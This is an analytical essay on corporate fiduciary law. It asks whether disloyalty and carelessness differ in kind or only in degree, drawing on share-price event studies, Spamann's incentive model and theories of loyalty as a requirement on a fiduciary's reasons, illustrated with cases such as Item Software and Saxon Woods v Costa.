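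Scott says we should classify loafing according to what the classification is for. He would leave breaches of care to markets, and he thinks loafing should be left to them too. Excess pay is different because it is often hidden. Colleagues notice when a manager goes home at lunchtime, but they may not notice if she approves an inflated invoice and the supplier secretly passes $20,000 back to her.

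A derivative suit gives the shareholder's lawyer a reason to look for hidden payments, because the lawyer earns a fee if the suit succeeds. Scott adds that the threat of a suit pushes managers to seek their rewards openly, where boards and investors can object. If he is right, the market's ability to monitor pay depends partly on the liability that Fischel and Bradley think the market can replace.

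Schwartz, a consultant to the Institute's project, thinks the equivalence is "too shallow" because self-dealing can pay so much more than shirking. The manager in the example can skip at most 2,000 hours a year, so the most she can gain from idleness is a full salary for no work, but there is no such limit on what she might steal. (The owners' losses from idleness have no such limit either. In *Francis*, the mother's neglect let her sons take millions.) Schwartz also doubts that people ambitious enough to reach the top of a company are inclined to avoid hard work. He disagrees with Fischel and Bradley about how common shirking is, and neither side offers data.

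Fischel and Bradley can accommodate the point about large gains, because they say that liability matters more as the gains from a breach grow. They make an exception for "large one-shot frauds", such as managers distributing all of a firm's assets to themselves. An exception based on size is consistent with the degree thesis. But a manager can steal a fortune in one transaction and gains little from each hour of shirking, so in practice a rule based on the size of the manager's gain would single out disloyalty.

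### What share prices showed

Fischel and Bradley also looked for evidence in share prices. If investors value derivative suits, a company's shares should fall when a court unexpectedly dismisses one and rise when a court lets one continue. They collected 48 court decisions from 1962 to 1983 about companies listed on the New York or American Stock Exchange. Courts dismissed the suit in 32 cases and let it continue in 16. Four of the decisions concerned the same company, Zapata.

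For each decision they calculated an abnormal return, which is the part of a share's movement that the wider market does not explain:

abnormal return = actual return − (a + b × market return)

Here *a* and *b* describe how the share usually moved with the market. Fischel and Bradley estimated them from the 240 trading days ending 41 days before the decision. If a share that normally matches the market rises by 0.3 per cent on a day when the market rises by 1 per cent, its abnormal return is −0.7 per cent.

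On the day of the decision, shares fell by an average of 0.69 per cent when suits were dismissed and rose by 1.09 per cent when they continued. Only the fall was significant at the 5 per cent level, meaning chance alone would produce a fall that large less than 5 per cent of the time. Neither effect was significant over five days. Fischel and Bradley concluded that derivative suits are not an important check on managers, though they warned that the sample was small and investors might have foreseen some of the decisions.

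Fischel and Bradley then looked separately at suits that explicitly alleged disloyalty. Shares fell by 0.76 per cent after the 11 dismissals and rose by 1.00 per cent when the other six suits continued. Neither change was significant, and both were close to the averages for all suits. They took this as evidence that investors do not value loyalty suits more than other suits, and so as evidence against the Institute's distinction.

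Scott reran the study with his research assistant, Greg Shrock. They removed several decisions in which the shareholder had sued on behalf of a company other than the one listed. One suit listed under the broadcaster ABC, for example, was really on behalf of Kittyhawk Television. That left 27 dismissals. They also ran a version that added 11 rulings in which appeal courts upheld dismissals. This version had 38 decisions and counted some lawsuits twice.

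They classed a suit as a loyalty case if the plaintiffs alleged that managers had enriched themselves. Most of these suits were about managers' pay. The table shows average abnormal returns after dismissals, with t-statistics in brackets. A t-statistic above 1.96 or below -1.96 is significant at the 5 per cent level.

| Dismissals | Number | Decision day | Decision day and next day |
|---|---|---|---|
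| All, Fischel and Bradley | 32 | −0.69% (−2.13) | −0.65% (−1.42) |
| Loyalty, Fischel and Bradley | 11 | −0.76% (−1.16) | −0.55% (−0.59) |
| Loyalty, Scott | 17 | −1.01% (−1.72) | −1.66% (−1.97) |
| Other suits, Scott | 21 | −0.44% (−1.19) | −0.09% (−0.16) |

(Scott's text gives the decision-day fall for loyalty cases as 1.07 per cent, but his table gives 1.007, and only the figure in the table fits his average for all 38 decisions.)

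The pattern is what Scott would expect if investors valued loyalty suits more. Neither decision-day fall is significant at the 5 per cent level, but the two-day fall for loyalty cases just is. Scott acknowledges that the evidence is still weak. His argument depends on a difference between the two groups. If we treat them as independent, his figures imply a t-statistic for that difference of only about 0.8 on the decision day and 1.6 over two days.

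The result for loyalty cases also depends on including the appeals. Without them, the two-day fall is 1.47 per cent and is not significant. Scott had expected appeal rulings to affect prices less than the original dismissals, because investors usually expect appeal courts to agree with lower courts. But including the appeals made the loyalty effect larger.

The other group is also a poor sample of carelessness. In 14 of its 21 decisions, the main allegation was that managers had made or allowed illegal payments, such as foreign bribes, which might have made the company richer. In the remaining seven, shares fell by 0.76 per cent on the decision day, close to the fall in loyalty cases. Scott's corrections also turned the gain Fischel and Bradley had found when suits continued into a small, insignificant loss, a result he calls disappointing for his own view.

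Even a much larger study of this kind might not show how much liability matters. Scott points out that if lawsuits deter managers well, shareholders will catch misconduct early, when the sums are small compared with the value of a listed company. Demsetz adds that the risk of dishonesty may depend mainly on the type of business, since "cash is easier to carry than steel mills". In that case, the outcome of one suit would barely change what investors expect. He compares this with fire insurance, which can be valuable even if premiums do not change when a court dismisses a single claim.

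Share prices could help determine how much courts should enforce each duty, but they could not show that the breaches are the same kind of wrong, because investors might value recovering $20 million from a thief as much as recovering it from a careless driver who burned down a warehouse.

### Whether shirking is a breach of care at all

Fischel and Bradley's equivalence supports the degree thesis only if shirking is a breach of care, which is debatable. A manager who knows she owes the owners another 200 hours but plays golf instead because she prefers it is serving herself rather than the owners. If that makes her disloyal, the $20,000 example compares two breaches of loyalty, and someone who thinks loyalty and care differ in kind can accept that those two breaches are equivalent.

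Courts have not settled whether a director's inaction breaches the duty of care or the duty of loyalty. The New Jersey court in *Francis* treated the mother's inactivity as negligence. But in *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), the Delaware Supreme Court held that directors who knowingly fail to monitor their company breach the duty of loyalty. *Splitting Caremark* (2026), named after the Delaware case that set out the duty to monitor, proposes dividing that duty and basing the part concerned with agency costs on the duty of care.

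If all knowing idleness counted as disloyalty, a court would have to decide whether the manager knew that she was doing too little or honestly thought she was doing enough, even though the evidence of her effort might look the same in both cases.

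## A formal model of the continuum, and the honest mistakes it leaves out

The $20,000 example compares only two managers. Spamann, a law professor at Harvard, built a general model that applies similar reasoning to every decision a manager makes. He wanted to explain why the charters of large American companies waive damages for careless decisions. He treats a lawsuit as one more way of adjusting a manager's pay, which leads him to put carelessness and disloyalty on a single scale.

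### Paying for effort that nobody can see

In the model, shareholders hire a manager, who then chooses how much effort to make, such as how many hours to work or how thoroughly to study a merger. More effort makes the company more valuable but takes more of her time and energy. Since the shareholders cannot see her effort, they pay her according to a noisy signal of it, such as the share price, which also depends on interest rates, competitors and luck.

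In the simplest version, the manager gets a salary plus a share of whatever the signal shows:

pay = salary + α × signal

A larger α gives her more reason to work. It also makes her pay depend more on luck, and since she dislikes risk, the shareholders must raise her salary to make up for it. The best compromise is

α = v / (1 + c × r × variance)

Here v is the value of a unit of effort to the company, c measures how quickly effort becomes unpleasant for her, r measures how much she dislikes risk, and the variance measures how noisy the signal is. Suppose v and c are both 1, r is 0.25 and the variance is 4. Then α is 0.5, so she keeps 50 cents of each extra dollar. If the signal had no noise, α would be 1 and she would keep the whole dollar, as if she owned the company.

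### Adding a court's verdict

Spamann treats a court's verdict on whether the manager made the right decision as a second noisy signal of what she did. Judges make mistakes, but share prices can be misleading too, and a court can read internal projections and memos that investors never saw.

In 1979, the economists Bengt Holmström and Steven Shavell showed that the best contract uses any free signal that adds information about what the agent did, a result known as the informativeness principle. Holmström (2016) adds the converse in *Pay for Performance and Beyond*, that a contract should leave out information that reveals nothing about the agent's choice. The Nobel Prize's *Popular information* on his work gives the example of a manager whose pay depends only on her own company's share price, so luck can raise or lower it. It is better to compare her company with others in the same industry,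 because their share prices help to show how much of a rise or fall was luck.

The principle allows signals to have different weights. Suppose the noise in the share price and the noise in the verdict are independent, with variances of 4 and 16. If the share price gets a weight of w and the verdict gets 1 − w, the variance of the combined signal is 4w² + 16(1 − w)².

| Weight on share price | Weight on verdict | Variance of combined signal |
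|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 0.2 | 3.2 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 0 | 1 | 16 |

The best weights are inversely proportional to the variances, which gives 0.8 to the share price and 0.2 to the verdict. The verdict has four times the variance of the share price, but including it at this small weight still reduces the variance of the combined estimate from 4 to 3.2. Weighting the two equally would raise the variance above 4, so it would be worse than ignoring the verdict.

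With the less noisy signal, the best α in the earlier example rises from 0.5 to about 0.56, of which about 0.44 depends on the share price and 0.11 on the verdict. The manager has more reason to work, but her pay depends less on the share price. The total gain to her and the shareholders rises by about 11 per cent.

Spamann describes how this might work for a director who owns 0.1 per cent of the company. The company could replace her shares with their value in cash, options that pay her 0.1 per cent of any rise in the company's value, and liability for 0.1 per cent of any fall that a court blames on the board. If the court blamed the board for every fall, her position would not change. But if it sometimes clears a blameless board, she loses less to bad luck. The company can then raise her liability slightly, give her fewer options and pay her more in cash. Because she values a safe dollar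 more than a risky one, this costs the shareholders less while leaving her as well off and with as much reason to do a good job.

In these examples, Spamann suggests that a chief executive might pay 1 per cent of the loss and each director 0.1 per cent. For a mistake that loses $1 billion, the chief executive would owe $10 million and each director $1 million.

### When a lawsuit is worth its cost

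Spamann therefore concludes that only the cost of litigation can justify excluding managers' liability for carelessness altogether.

This conflicts with the common view, which Fischel and Bradley share, that liability would make managers too cautious. Spamann replies that the duty of care requires managers to take good risks, so a court that applied it correctly would penalize timidity. He accepts that courts will make mistakes and that random ones discourage risk-taking, because a manager who takes a bigger gamble can expect to owe more if a court wrongly blames her. But the company can offset this by giving her stock options, which are worth more when the company takes risks, or courts could penalize only excessive caution. He also points out that the directors in *Van Gorkom* were faulted for accepting a safe cash offer.

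Rewarding what a court can see may also lead a manager to neglect what it cannot, just as a teacher whose pay depends on test scores may teach to the test. Spamann answers that a listed company's share price reflects everything that affects its value, so a manager who neglects something important will suffer for it. A family trust has no share price, yet Spamann thinks liability may be especially useful for trusts because their beneficiaries have few other protections. His argument that a little liability always helps is therefore weaker for trustees, the most traditional fiduciaries, than for directors.

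Litigation is expensive. Spamann says legal fees in a large case can exceed $10 million, though this is small compared with what is at stake in a big company. Senior managers' time may cost more. If a week of the chief executive's attention adds 0.1 per cent to the value of a $50 billion company, a week spent giving evidence costs the company $50 million.

The benefits are probably modest for a listed company. The share price is already a fairly good signal, and shareholders can vote directors out or sell to someone who will replace them. Business decisions are also harder to judge than most medical ones, because thousands of doctors face much the same choice but few companies face Google's. Spamann calls the balance of costs and benefits an empirical question, and his figures are only illustrative.

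### Loyalty as the far end of a spectrum

Spamann thinks liability becomes more worthwhile as the conflict of interest gets more severe. Every manager has some conflict, because she suffers the stress of closing an old factory and enjoys the company jet, and the shareholders don't. A director who sells her own land to the company has a stronger conflict, so courts have more reason to intervene. Strict liability for disloyalty is therefore "merely one end of a spectrum".

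Delaware's treatment of takeovers fits this model. Directors who resist a takeover may be trying to keep their jobs, which is a stronger conflict of interest than usual but weaker than selling land to oneself. Delaware courts review these decisions under an intermediate standard, stricter than the business judgment rule and more lenient than entire fairness.

The equations do not establish the spectrum, though. In the simple version of the model, a verdict is more valuable when effort is worth more to the company or the share price is noisier, and less valuable when courts make more mistakes. No term measures how severe the conflict is. The closest is c, the manager's distaste for effort. Raising c makes a verdict less valuable, because effort is then less worth paying for. Spamann's case for the spectrum rests on a plausible informal argument that more conflict leaves more for courts to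 correct.

The spectrum also does not explain why disloyal directors owe full damages. Spamann's analysis usually favours partial liability. He acknowledges that the law differs here, but thinks Delaware courts can soften the result when they calculate the loss. He allows an exception for evidence that could not exist if the manager had been loyal, because honest managers would then never face the severe penalties. This would justify harsh treatment of someone who forges invoices, but also of a manager whose diary proves that she spent a year playing golf instead of working. The exception therefore depends on how clear the evidence is, not on how severe the conflict was.

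Spamann mentions that the law could instead define disloyalty by the offender's state of mind, but objects that courts can rarely observe this, so the distinction would blur in practice. That is a reason for courts to look at conflicts rather than motives, but it doesn't settle whether two people with different motives have committed the same wrong.

### Models with full liability or hidden information

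Engert and Goldlücke (2016), in *Why agents need discretion*, reach a more lenient conclusion about carelessness because they assume a manager who loses in court must pay for all the harm, up to everything she owns. In one of their examples, a safe project brings in 700, and a risky one brings in either 1,000 or nothing. Shareholders want the risky project if its chance of success is above 70 per cent.

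Suppose the manager learns that the chance of success is 95 per cent. The risky project is then worth 950 on average. But if she earns a fixed salary, she gains nothing from the extra 250, so she will choose the safe project if there is any chance that a court would blame her for a failure.

A bonus for success can encourage a manager to take a risk. Engert and Goldlücke show that if her pay rises in a straight line with the company's revenue, courts should never hold her liable for poor judgment, but should still hold her liable for failing to inform herself. If the company can design her pay more freely, courts should impose some liability for poor judgment, but only when their verdicts are accurate enough.

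Courts sometimes do best to ignore a signal that contains information, which seems to conflict with the informativeness principle. The reason is that full liability can give the verdict too much weight, and the table above shows that this can be worse than giving it none. Engert and Goldlücke agree that a suitable cap on damages would usually let courts use noisier signals, but they doubt that courts could set the right cap. It would depend on how hard the case was to judge, how rich the manager was and how much she disliked risk.

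They disagree with Spamann about how finely courts and companies can adjust liability. Both models explain why courts are lenient about carelessness without assuming that it differs in kind from disloyalty.

Bunting (2021), in *A Simple Model of Corporate Fiduciary Duties*, models the two duties as responses to different problems. The duty of care responds to hidden effort, which economists call moral hazard, and the duty of loyalty responds to hidden information, which they call adverse selection. A careless manager works too little, while a disloyal one conceals something she knows, such as who owns the company on the other side of a deal. In many models, a principal can uncover hidden information by offering several contracts and seeing which one the agent picks. Bunting's principal cannot do this and must rely on an outside auditor, such as a court.

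Bunting's model gives economists a reason to treat the duties of loyalty and care as solutions to different problems. It does not show that breaches of the two duties differ in kind, because hidden effort and hidden information often occur together, as when a manager plays golf and then reports a full day's work.

### Whether agents care only about themselves

Spamann assumes that directors and managers are narrowly self-interested and respond only to money. He acknowledges that some scholars think outside directors, who are not employees of the company, act partly from altruism. If those scholars are right, he says, his analysis does not apply to outside directors. But he suspects that money does matter to them, because companies increasingly require them to own shares.

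Brooks (2018), in *Loyalty and Agency in Economic Theory*, uses a simple game to show what the assumption leaves out. A principal has $2, which will grow to $4 if an agent manages it. A disloyal agent can take $3 of this and leave the principal with $1. If the principal expects the agent to be selfish, she keeps her $2 and nobody gains. If she expects the agent to do whatever is best for her, she hands over the money and ends up with $4. (Brooks leaves out the agent's fee.)

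A contractarian can reply that the threat of a large enough penalty would achieve the same result, which is true if a court is likely to discover the theft. Otherwise, the principal does better with an agent who would not steal even without that threat.

Brooks also cites an experiment by Hoeppner, Korobkin and Stremitzer which suggests that fiduciaries may keep promises they would break if acting for themselves, even when the incentives are the same. But he notes that acting for someone else can also make people feel freer to break a promise if they feel no loyalty to the principal. This mixed evidence gives some reason to doubt that incentives explain everything agents do.

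If some agents are loyal without being forced to be, Spamann's spectrum ranks cases by how strong the temptation is, not by how wrong the conduct is. Two directors might each sell land to their own companies, and so face the same conflict of interest. One charges a fair price and the other charges double that. Both are at the same point on the spectrum, although only the second has cheated the company.

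### A third way to lose $20,000

A loyal manager can also lose money. The third manager works all 2,000 hours and takes nothing beyond her salary, but she misreads a sales forecast and orders goods that the company has to throw away. The owners lose $20,000, as they did when the first manager played golf and when the second overpaid herself.

The three managers have done different things:

- Shirking is knowingly giving less effort than one promised. The first manager did this.
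- Self-dealing is using one's position to gain at the principal's expense. The second manager did this.
- Honest incapacity is failing the principal through lack of skill or information, while trying to serve. The third manager did this.

The owners cannot tell from the size of the loss which of these has happened. Economists often describe a worker's results with the equation

output = ability + effort + luck

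Holmström used an equation of this kind to study career concerns. According to VoxEU's *Bengt Holmström and the black box of the firm*, the agents in his model work hard to persuade the market that they are talented, even if their wages are fixed. They can do this only because employers cannot see talent and effort separately.

Suppose the owners expect a manager to produce $250,000 of output, $200,000 from her effort and $50,000 from her ability. They receive that total minus any money she takes.

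| What happened | Ability | Effort | Luck | Money taken | Owners receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing went wrong | $50,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $250,000 |
| Shirking | $50,000 | $180,000 | $0 | $0 | $230,000 |
| Self-dealing | $50,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $20,000 | $230,000 |
| Honest incapacity | $30,000 | $200,000 | $0 | $0 | $230,000 |
| Bad luck | $50,000 | $200,000 | −$20,000 | $0 | $230,000 |

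Watching the results for longer helps the owners rule out bad luck, because good and bad years tend to cancel out. If luck has a standard deviation of $40,000 in one year, its average over 16 independent years has a standard deviation of $10,000. But a manager who always shirks and a manager who always lacks skill will both average $230,000, however long the owners watch. The owners need other evidence to tell these two apart, such as a record of hours worked, and they need to look at the accounts to detect the self-dealer.

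A lawsuit can produce such evidence, but a verdict on whether the manager made a good decision may not separate ability from effort either. A court can decide that the order for goods was foolish without finding out whether she was lazy or confused. If her ability affects both the share price and the verdict, the verdict also adds less information than it seemed to.

The earlier illustration shows how much less if the variances stay at 4 and 16 but uncertainty about her ability accounts for 2 of each. The two signals then share some of their noise, and Spamann's formula for correlated signals gives them weights of 0.875 and 0.125. Combining them reduces the variance only from 4 to 3.75, instead of to 3.2. If uncertainty about her ability accounted for all 4 units of noise in the share price, the best weight on the verdict would be zero.

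### Why incentives join shirking to self-dealing

In Spamann's model, the manager chooses to shirk or self-deal because she gains from it, and a large enough penalty would deter her from either. This supports the degree thesis for these two wrongs. The manager who misread the forecast gained nothing from her mistake and did not choose to make it. If she was already doing her best, a larger penalty would have made her more anxious without improving her reading of the forecast.

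An economist can reply that penalties still affect a manager's earlier choices. A manager who knows she will have to pay for incompetent decisions has a reason to take a course, hire an adviser or turn the job down. This is a good defence of the law's objective standard of care. It also means the model can cover some incompetence, because someone who takes a job she knows she cannot do has put her salary ahead of the principal's interests.

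But the reply works only for people who know their limits. A manager who sincerely overestimates her skill will see no reason to take the course or refuse the job. The law may still make her pay, perhaps to compensate the owners, but she had no conflict of interest for the penalty to correct. Her mistake therefore doesn't belong on a spectrum that runs from mild conflicts to severe ones like self-dealing.

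Brooks sets aside the legal division between loyalty and care and treats any intentional failure of care as a breach of loyalty. By this definition, the manager who knowingly plays golf on company time is disloyal, but the one who misreads the forecast is not. Brooks finds a related distinction in the early twentieth-century economist Frank Knight, who wrote that trustworthiness depends on both competence and elementary morality. Brooks explains that we need to know both that an agent can get the job done and that she will.

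Brooks adopts this definition for a survey of economic theory. He does not argue that courts should use it, and he says the legal categories are useful in practice. Some economists who share his interest in incentives also distinguish shirking from self-dealing. He reports that Robert Cooter and Bradley Freedman think the law should infer disloyalty from appearances, because misappropriation is profitable and hard to prove, but should keep its ordinary burden of proof for neglect, which is less tempting.

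Still, his definition shows that the degree thesis could be right about shirking and self-dealing but wrong about the duty of care as a whole. It also leaves some hard cases. Suppose the manager who misread the forecast begins to suspect that she lacks the skill to read forecasts, but says nothing because she wants to keep her job. She still cannot read them, and her next mistake may look exactly like the last one. But she is now knowingly letting the owners rely on a skill she doubts she has.

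## Loyalty as a requirement on the agent's reasons

The manager who hides her doubts about her skill does the same work as before and does it no worse, so if she has become disloyal, her reasons have changed. One defence of the kind thesis starts from this thought and holds that the duty of care concerns how well a fiduciary acts, while the duty of loyalty concerns why she acts as she does, or how she reaches her decisions. On this view, carelessness is not a mild form of disloyalty.

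### Misusing a power by making a good decision

Suppose a trustee holds $100,000 for three grandchildren and may divide it as he thinks best. He looks into their circumstances thoroughly, then gives everything to Anna because he dislikes the politics of the other two. He gains nothing from this, and a fair-minded trustee might well have made the same choice because Anna is ill and out of work.

In *Prescriptive Fiduciary Duties* (2018), the legal scholar Lionel Smith argues that a fiduciary may use his powers only in what he believes are the beneficiary's best interests. If he uses them for any other reason, he misuses them and his decision is voidable, meaning a court can undo it, even if he had no conflict of interest and made no profit. Smith cites recent decisions in which the UK Supreme Court applied this rule to trustees and directors.

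A court that undid the gift would not be ruling that Anna should get nothing, because the same gift would stand if another trustee made it for a good reason. More research would not have made the first gift valid, since the trustee already knew plenty about the grandchildren.

Lionel Smith concludes that loyalty is a condition on using a power properly, and not strictly a duty. In *Can We Be Obliged to Be Selfless?* (2014), he says that a strict duty corresponds to a right that someone else holds. No grandchild has a right to a particular share, and the trustee doesn't have to make a gift today. Treating loyalty as a condition also explains why a trustee generally cannot hand his decisions to someone else or promise in advance how he will decide. Either way, he would not be using his own judgement about what is best for the beneficiary when the time came.

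The condition covers only the powers a fiduciary holds for someone else. Smith imagines telling his lawyer, "Give me all your money". Handing it over would serve Smith's interests, but the lawyer can refuse without being disloyal.

Smith also rejects the idea that fiduciary loyalty is the highest degree of ordinary fair dealing. A fiduciary has to decide on someone else's behalf, and Smith thinks ordinary fairness, however strict, never amounts to that.

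### A sales director's double game

An English case shows how hard it can be to see what is wrong with a disloyal act by looking only at the act. Item Software was a small company that mainly sold software made by another firm, Isograph. In November 1998 its managing director, Dehghani, set out to get better terms from Isograph. Fassihi, the sales and marketing director, urged him to drive a hard bargain.

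Fassihi had secretly approached Isograph and proposed to sell its products through a company of his own. He was telling Isograph to drop Item while encouraging Dehghani to hold out for more. The talks failed, and Isograph gave notice to end the contract. Fassihi didn't get the business either. Item dismissed him and sued for the profits it had lost.

Fassihi's advice to Dehghani was defensible, since an honest sales director might have said the same thing, and the trial court found that it had not influenced Dehghani. According to Humphreys' law report, *Director betrayed loyalty to his company*, this part of Item's claim failed because Fassihi's misconduct had not caused the talks to collapse. But Item won on the ground that Fassihi should have told the company what he was doing. If he had, Item could have removed him and tried to settle with Isograph.

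The Court of Appeal agreed in 2004. It held that directors have a general duty to report their own misconduct, although the House of Lords had held in *Bell v Lever Brothers* (1932) that employees do not. Thompsons' *own up own up*, a law firm's note on the 2004 case, describes this duty as part of a director's duty of loyalty.

Galoob and Leib (2018), in *Fiduciary Loyalty, Inside and Out*, describe the court's route as roundabout. A more direct one, they say, would have been to hold that Fassihi was disloyal because he was trying to take Item's business, even though the same advice from a director who wanted the talks to succeed would have been fine. They do not favour either route, and argue that Fassihi's reasons matter on both. In their view, loyalty sets standards for a fiduciary's thinking as well as her behaviour. They identify three:

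- **Deliberation:** she must give the principal's interests proper weight when she decides what to do.
- **Conscientiousness:** she must act for suitable reasons. A saboteur may think through the principal's problems as carefully as a loyal agent would, but she does so in order to wreck his plans.
- **Robustness:** her commitment must survive at least some changes in circumstances, such as a better offer.

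*Fassihi* illustrates the theory better than it supports it. The court enforced a duty to act, specifically to speak up, and did not hold that giving sound advice for a treacherous reason was itself a breach. A contractarian could easily explain the duty to speak up, because any company would want to know if its sales director was negotiating against it.

### Adopting the principal's ends

According to Laby, a loyal fiduciary must adopt the principal's ends, meaning that she must make his goals her own. He thinks this requirement sets fiduciaries apart. Phrases like acting "for the benefit" of another are too broad, in his view, because they also describe people who are not fiduciaries, such as a builder working for a homeowner.

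Laby takes the idea from Immanuel Kant, who distinguished perfect duties from imperfect ones. A perfect duty is narrow and usually forbids something, such as taking a client's money. An imperfect duty requires a person to adopt a goal but leaves open how to pursue it. An adviser whose client wants to retire comfortably might buy shares or bonds, or tell the client to work two more years. Laby argues that the core of fiduciary duty is imperfect in this sense, so no list of required acts can capture it.

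Easterbrook and Fischel explain the missing list differently, arguing that it would cost too much to write. The two explanations are compatible, and we cannot tell from the duty's open-endedness which is right. Kant also raises a problem for Laby. Kant discussed imperfect duties mainly as part of ethics, not law, and held that nobody can force another person to adopt an end. A court can make an adviser act as if she had adopted her client's goals, but it may not be able to make her adopt them.

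Laby's account connects loyalty to care more closely than Lionel Smith's does. Someone who really adopts a goal looks for effective ways to reach it. If an adviser says she wants her client to retire comfortably but never finds out how pensions work, we may doubt that she wants it.

### Good motives with bad results

The manager in the previous section who misread a sales forecast was trying to serve the owners and failed because she lacked the ability. Lionel Smith says that carelessness is not disloyalty, and on the other accounts too, a sincere mistake does not make her disloyal.

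A recent English case is harder. The shareholders of Spring Media had agreed to work in good faith towards selling the company by the end of 2019. The board left the sale to its chairman, Francesco Costa, who stalled because he thought waiting would bring a much better price. He kept his fellow directors out of the process and let them believe he was following the agreement. Then the pandemic destroyed the prospect of a profitable sale.

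Costa had a large indirect stake in the company, and the trial judge accepted that he sincerely believed he was acting in everyone's interests. The judge summed up his attitude as "they will thank me in the long run" and found no breach of his duty to promote the company's success. In July 2026 the UK Supreme Court unanimously held in *Saxon Woods Investments Limited v Costa* (2026) that he had breached it. The duty of good faith covers a director's conduct as well as his thinking, so Costa could not deceive the board to pursue a plan he honestly preferred. The court upheld an order that he buy out a shareholder with 22 per cent of the company, at the value of the shares at the end of 2019.

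Gold (2009), in *The New Concept of Loyalty in Corporate Law*, explains that Delaware courts can likewise find a director disloyal for lying to shareholders, even if she has no conflict of interest and thinks the lie will make them richer. Gold suggests that loyalty includes being true to people, which means respecting the decisions that are theirs to make.

Costa's case is a problem for the view that loyalty is only a matter of meaning well. Lionel Smith can reply that a fiduciary must also use a power for the purpose it was given for, and the board gave Costa control of the sale to carry out its plan. Laby could say that Costa adopted an end the board had not chosen. Both replies are reasonable, but they make loyalty depend on whose plan the fiduciary is pursuing as well as on whether he cares about the principal.

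The case also fits poorly with Spamann's spectrum, which ranks breaches by how severe the conflict of interest is. Costa's interests were broadly aligned with those of the other investors, so his breach should fall near the mild end. A contractarian can still explain the result, because directors cannot supervise a colleague who lies to them. The court warned that the opposite rule would bring "chaos and paralysis" to company boards.

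### Bad motives with good results

The trustee who gave Anna the money is one example. Galoob and Leib offer real cases, but some are less clear than they suggest.

In *Nine Systems*, a Delaware case, the directors of a start-up approved a refinancing in 2002 that cut some shareholders' stake from 26 per cent to 2 per cent. The court found the price fair, because the company had been worth almost nothing, but held that the directors had still breached their duties because the process was unfair. They had relied on a scribbled valuation and scheduled meetings on the Sabbath and Jewish holidays, when the only independent director could not attend. Galoob and Leib say the directors had no conflict of interest, so only their defective deliberation can explain the breach. But the deal enlarged the stake of the shareholders who controlled the company, and the controlling group chose the meeting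 times. The court therefore had reasons for suspicion that had little to do with how the directors deliberated.

Another example concerns Elliot Friedman, an Alaskan lawyer who held $81,000 of settlement money in a trust account. He paid himself $18,000 in fees and costs from it before the claimants had agreed how to divide the settlement. He was owed more than he took, and he was rich enough to repay it, so his clients lost nothing. The Alaska Supreme Court still found a breach. Galoob and Leib argue that a contractarian cannot explain this, because people would not bargain for protection against a harmless act. But clients could have reason to bargain for a flat ban on early withdrawals, because they choose their lawyer before they know whether he will be able to repay them. The ban is a small burden and saves them from having to find out.

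Attempts are better evidence. Lawyers can face discipline for trying to break their professional rules, and American courts have found other fiduciaries disloyal for plotting a betrayal that never happened. Even some preparations too remote to count as an attempted crime are enough. Contract law, by contrast, does not recognize attempted breach. A supplier who tries to deliver late but accidentally delivers on time has kept the contract.

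Loyalty and care also differ in how they apply to attempts. A manager can try to steal and fail, but it makes little sense to say that she tried to be negligent and failed. This difference would be hard to explain if disloyalty were only a more serious form of carelessness.

### Serving only for pay

Most fiduciaries work for money. If loyalty required pure motives, nearly every lawyer and fund manager would be disloyal.

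Galoob and Leib, in *Motives and Fiduciary Loyalty*, answer that a fiduciary can have many motives, but is loyal only if they are compatible with giving the principal's interests weight of their own and continuing to do so if circumstances change. A lawyer can want her fee and also care whether her client wins. The two motives conflict only if wanting the fee would lead her to abandon or betray him.

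Courts sometimes face this conflict. Suppose Alice, a lawyer, is drawing up a will for Claude when Pete asks her to bring a lucrative lawsuit against several people, including Claude. American professional rules forbid her to sue a current client without his consent, but they allow her to sue a former client over an unrelated matter. They also let her stop working for Claude if this does not seriously harm him. Read literally, the rules allow Alice to drop Claude on Monday and sue him on Tuesday. Many courts refuse to let lawyers do this, which they call dropping a client "like a hot potato". One court asked whether the lawyer's main motive for leaving was to take on the richer client.

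A lawyer who truly serves only for pay is a harder case. Suppose she gives Claude excellent advice for thirty years because satisfied clients bring in more work, and no better offer ever tempts her to leave. By Galoob and Leib's test she is disloyal, since Claude's interests matter to her only as a source of fees. Few clients would complain, and it is hard to see what a court could do about her disloyalty.

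This case is less of a problem for Lionel Smith's account, which concerns how she uses her powers, not why she took the job. She uses them properly if she asks what is best for Claude each time she makes a decision for him, even if she asks only because she wants to be paid. A contractarian would go further and call her a success, because her good incentives lead her to do exactly what a devoted lawyer would do.

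### Not bothering to learn the job

The fourth case is the most likely to blur the line between the duties of loyalty and care. A new director never learns to read the company's financial statements. She is careless if she thinks she understands them well enough. But if she knows she does not understand them and cannot be bothered to learn, theories that base loyalty on the agent's reasons suggest that she is also disloyal.

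Lionel Smith thinks a fiduciary is disloyal if he stays at home and ignores the job he accepted. The fiduciary gains nothing by this, but he is consciously ignoring the beneficiary's interests. Galoob and Leib take a similar example from the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, a summary of American law. An agent who has to use his discretion flips a coin instead of finding out what he needs to know. He breaches his duty of good faith, even though the same choice would have been acceptable if he had honestly tried to inform himself.

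So neglect can breach either the duty of loyalty or the duty of care, depending on what the fiduciary knew and whether she cared. This fits Brooks's treatment of intentional neglect as disloyalty. It also means that the two duties can't be separated by distinguishing wrongful acts from failures to act.

Indifference comes in degrees, as a defender of the degree thesis can point out. Between the director who never suspects her ignorance and the one who shrugs it off, there is a director who half suspects it and avoids thinking about it. But these directors differ in how much they care about the company, not in how much money they lose. The indifferent director might be lucky and cost the company nothing, while the sincere one might ruin it.

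### Whether the law looks only at deeds

Stephen Smith (2016), in *The Deed Not the Motive*, rejects all of this. He argues that the law requires a fiduciary only to do her task, such as carrying out a trust or providing legal services, and not to do it loyally. In most fiduciary relationships, he adds, it isn't even possible to do the task loyally or disloyally.

Stephen Smith treats the rule against conflicts of interest as a precaution that makes fiduciaries more likely to do their tasks. Once we stop looking for a special duty of loyalty, he thinks, most fiduciary law turns out to be contract law, "broadly understood". His view is appealing when we consider a lawyer who has to file a claim by Friday. A judge can check whether she filed it and has no reason to ask whether she did so out of devotion.

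Lionel Smith's *The Cough Drops on Loyalty* (2024) replies that this overlooks a court's power to change people's legal position by setting a decision aside. Stephen Smith had classified remedies mainly by looking at orders directed at a person, such as an order to pay damages. When a court sets aside a decision because a fiduciary used her power for an improper purpose, it is faulting her reason for the decision rather than the decision itself.

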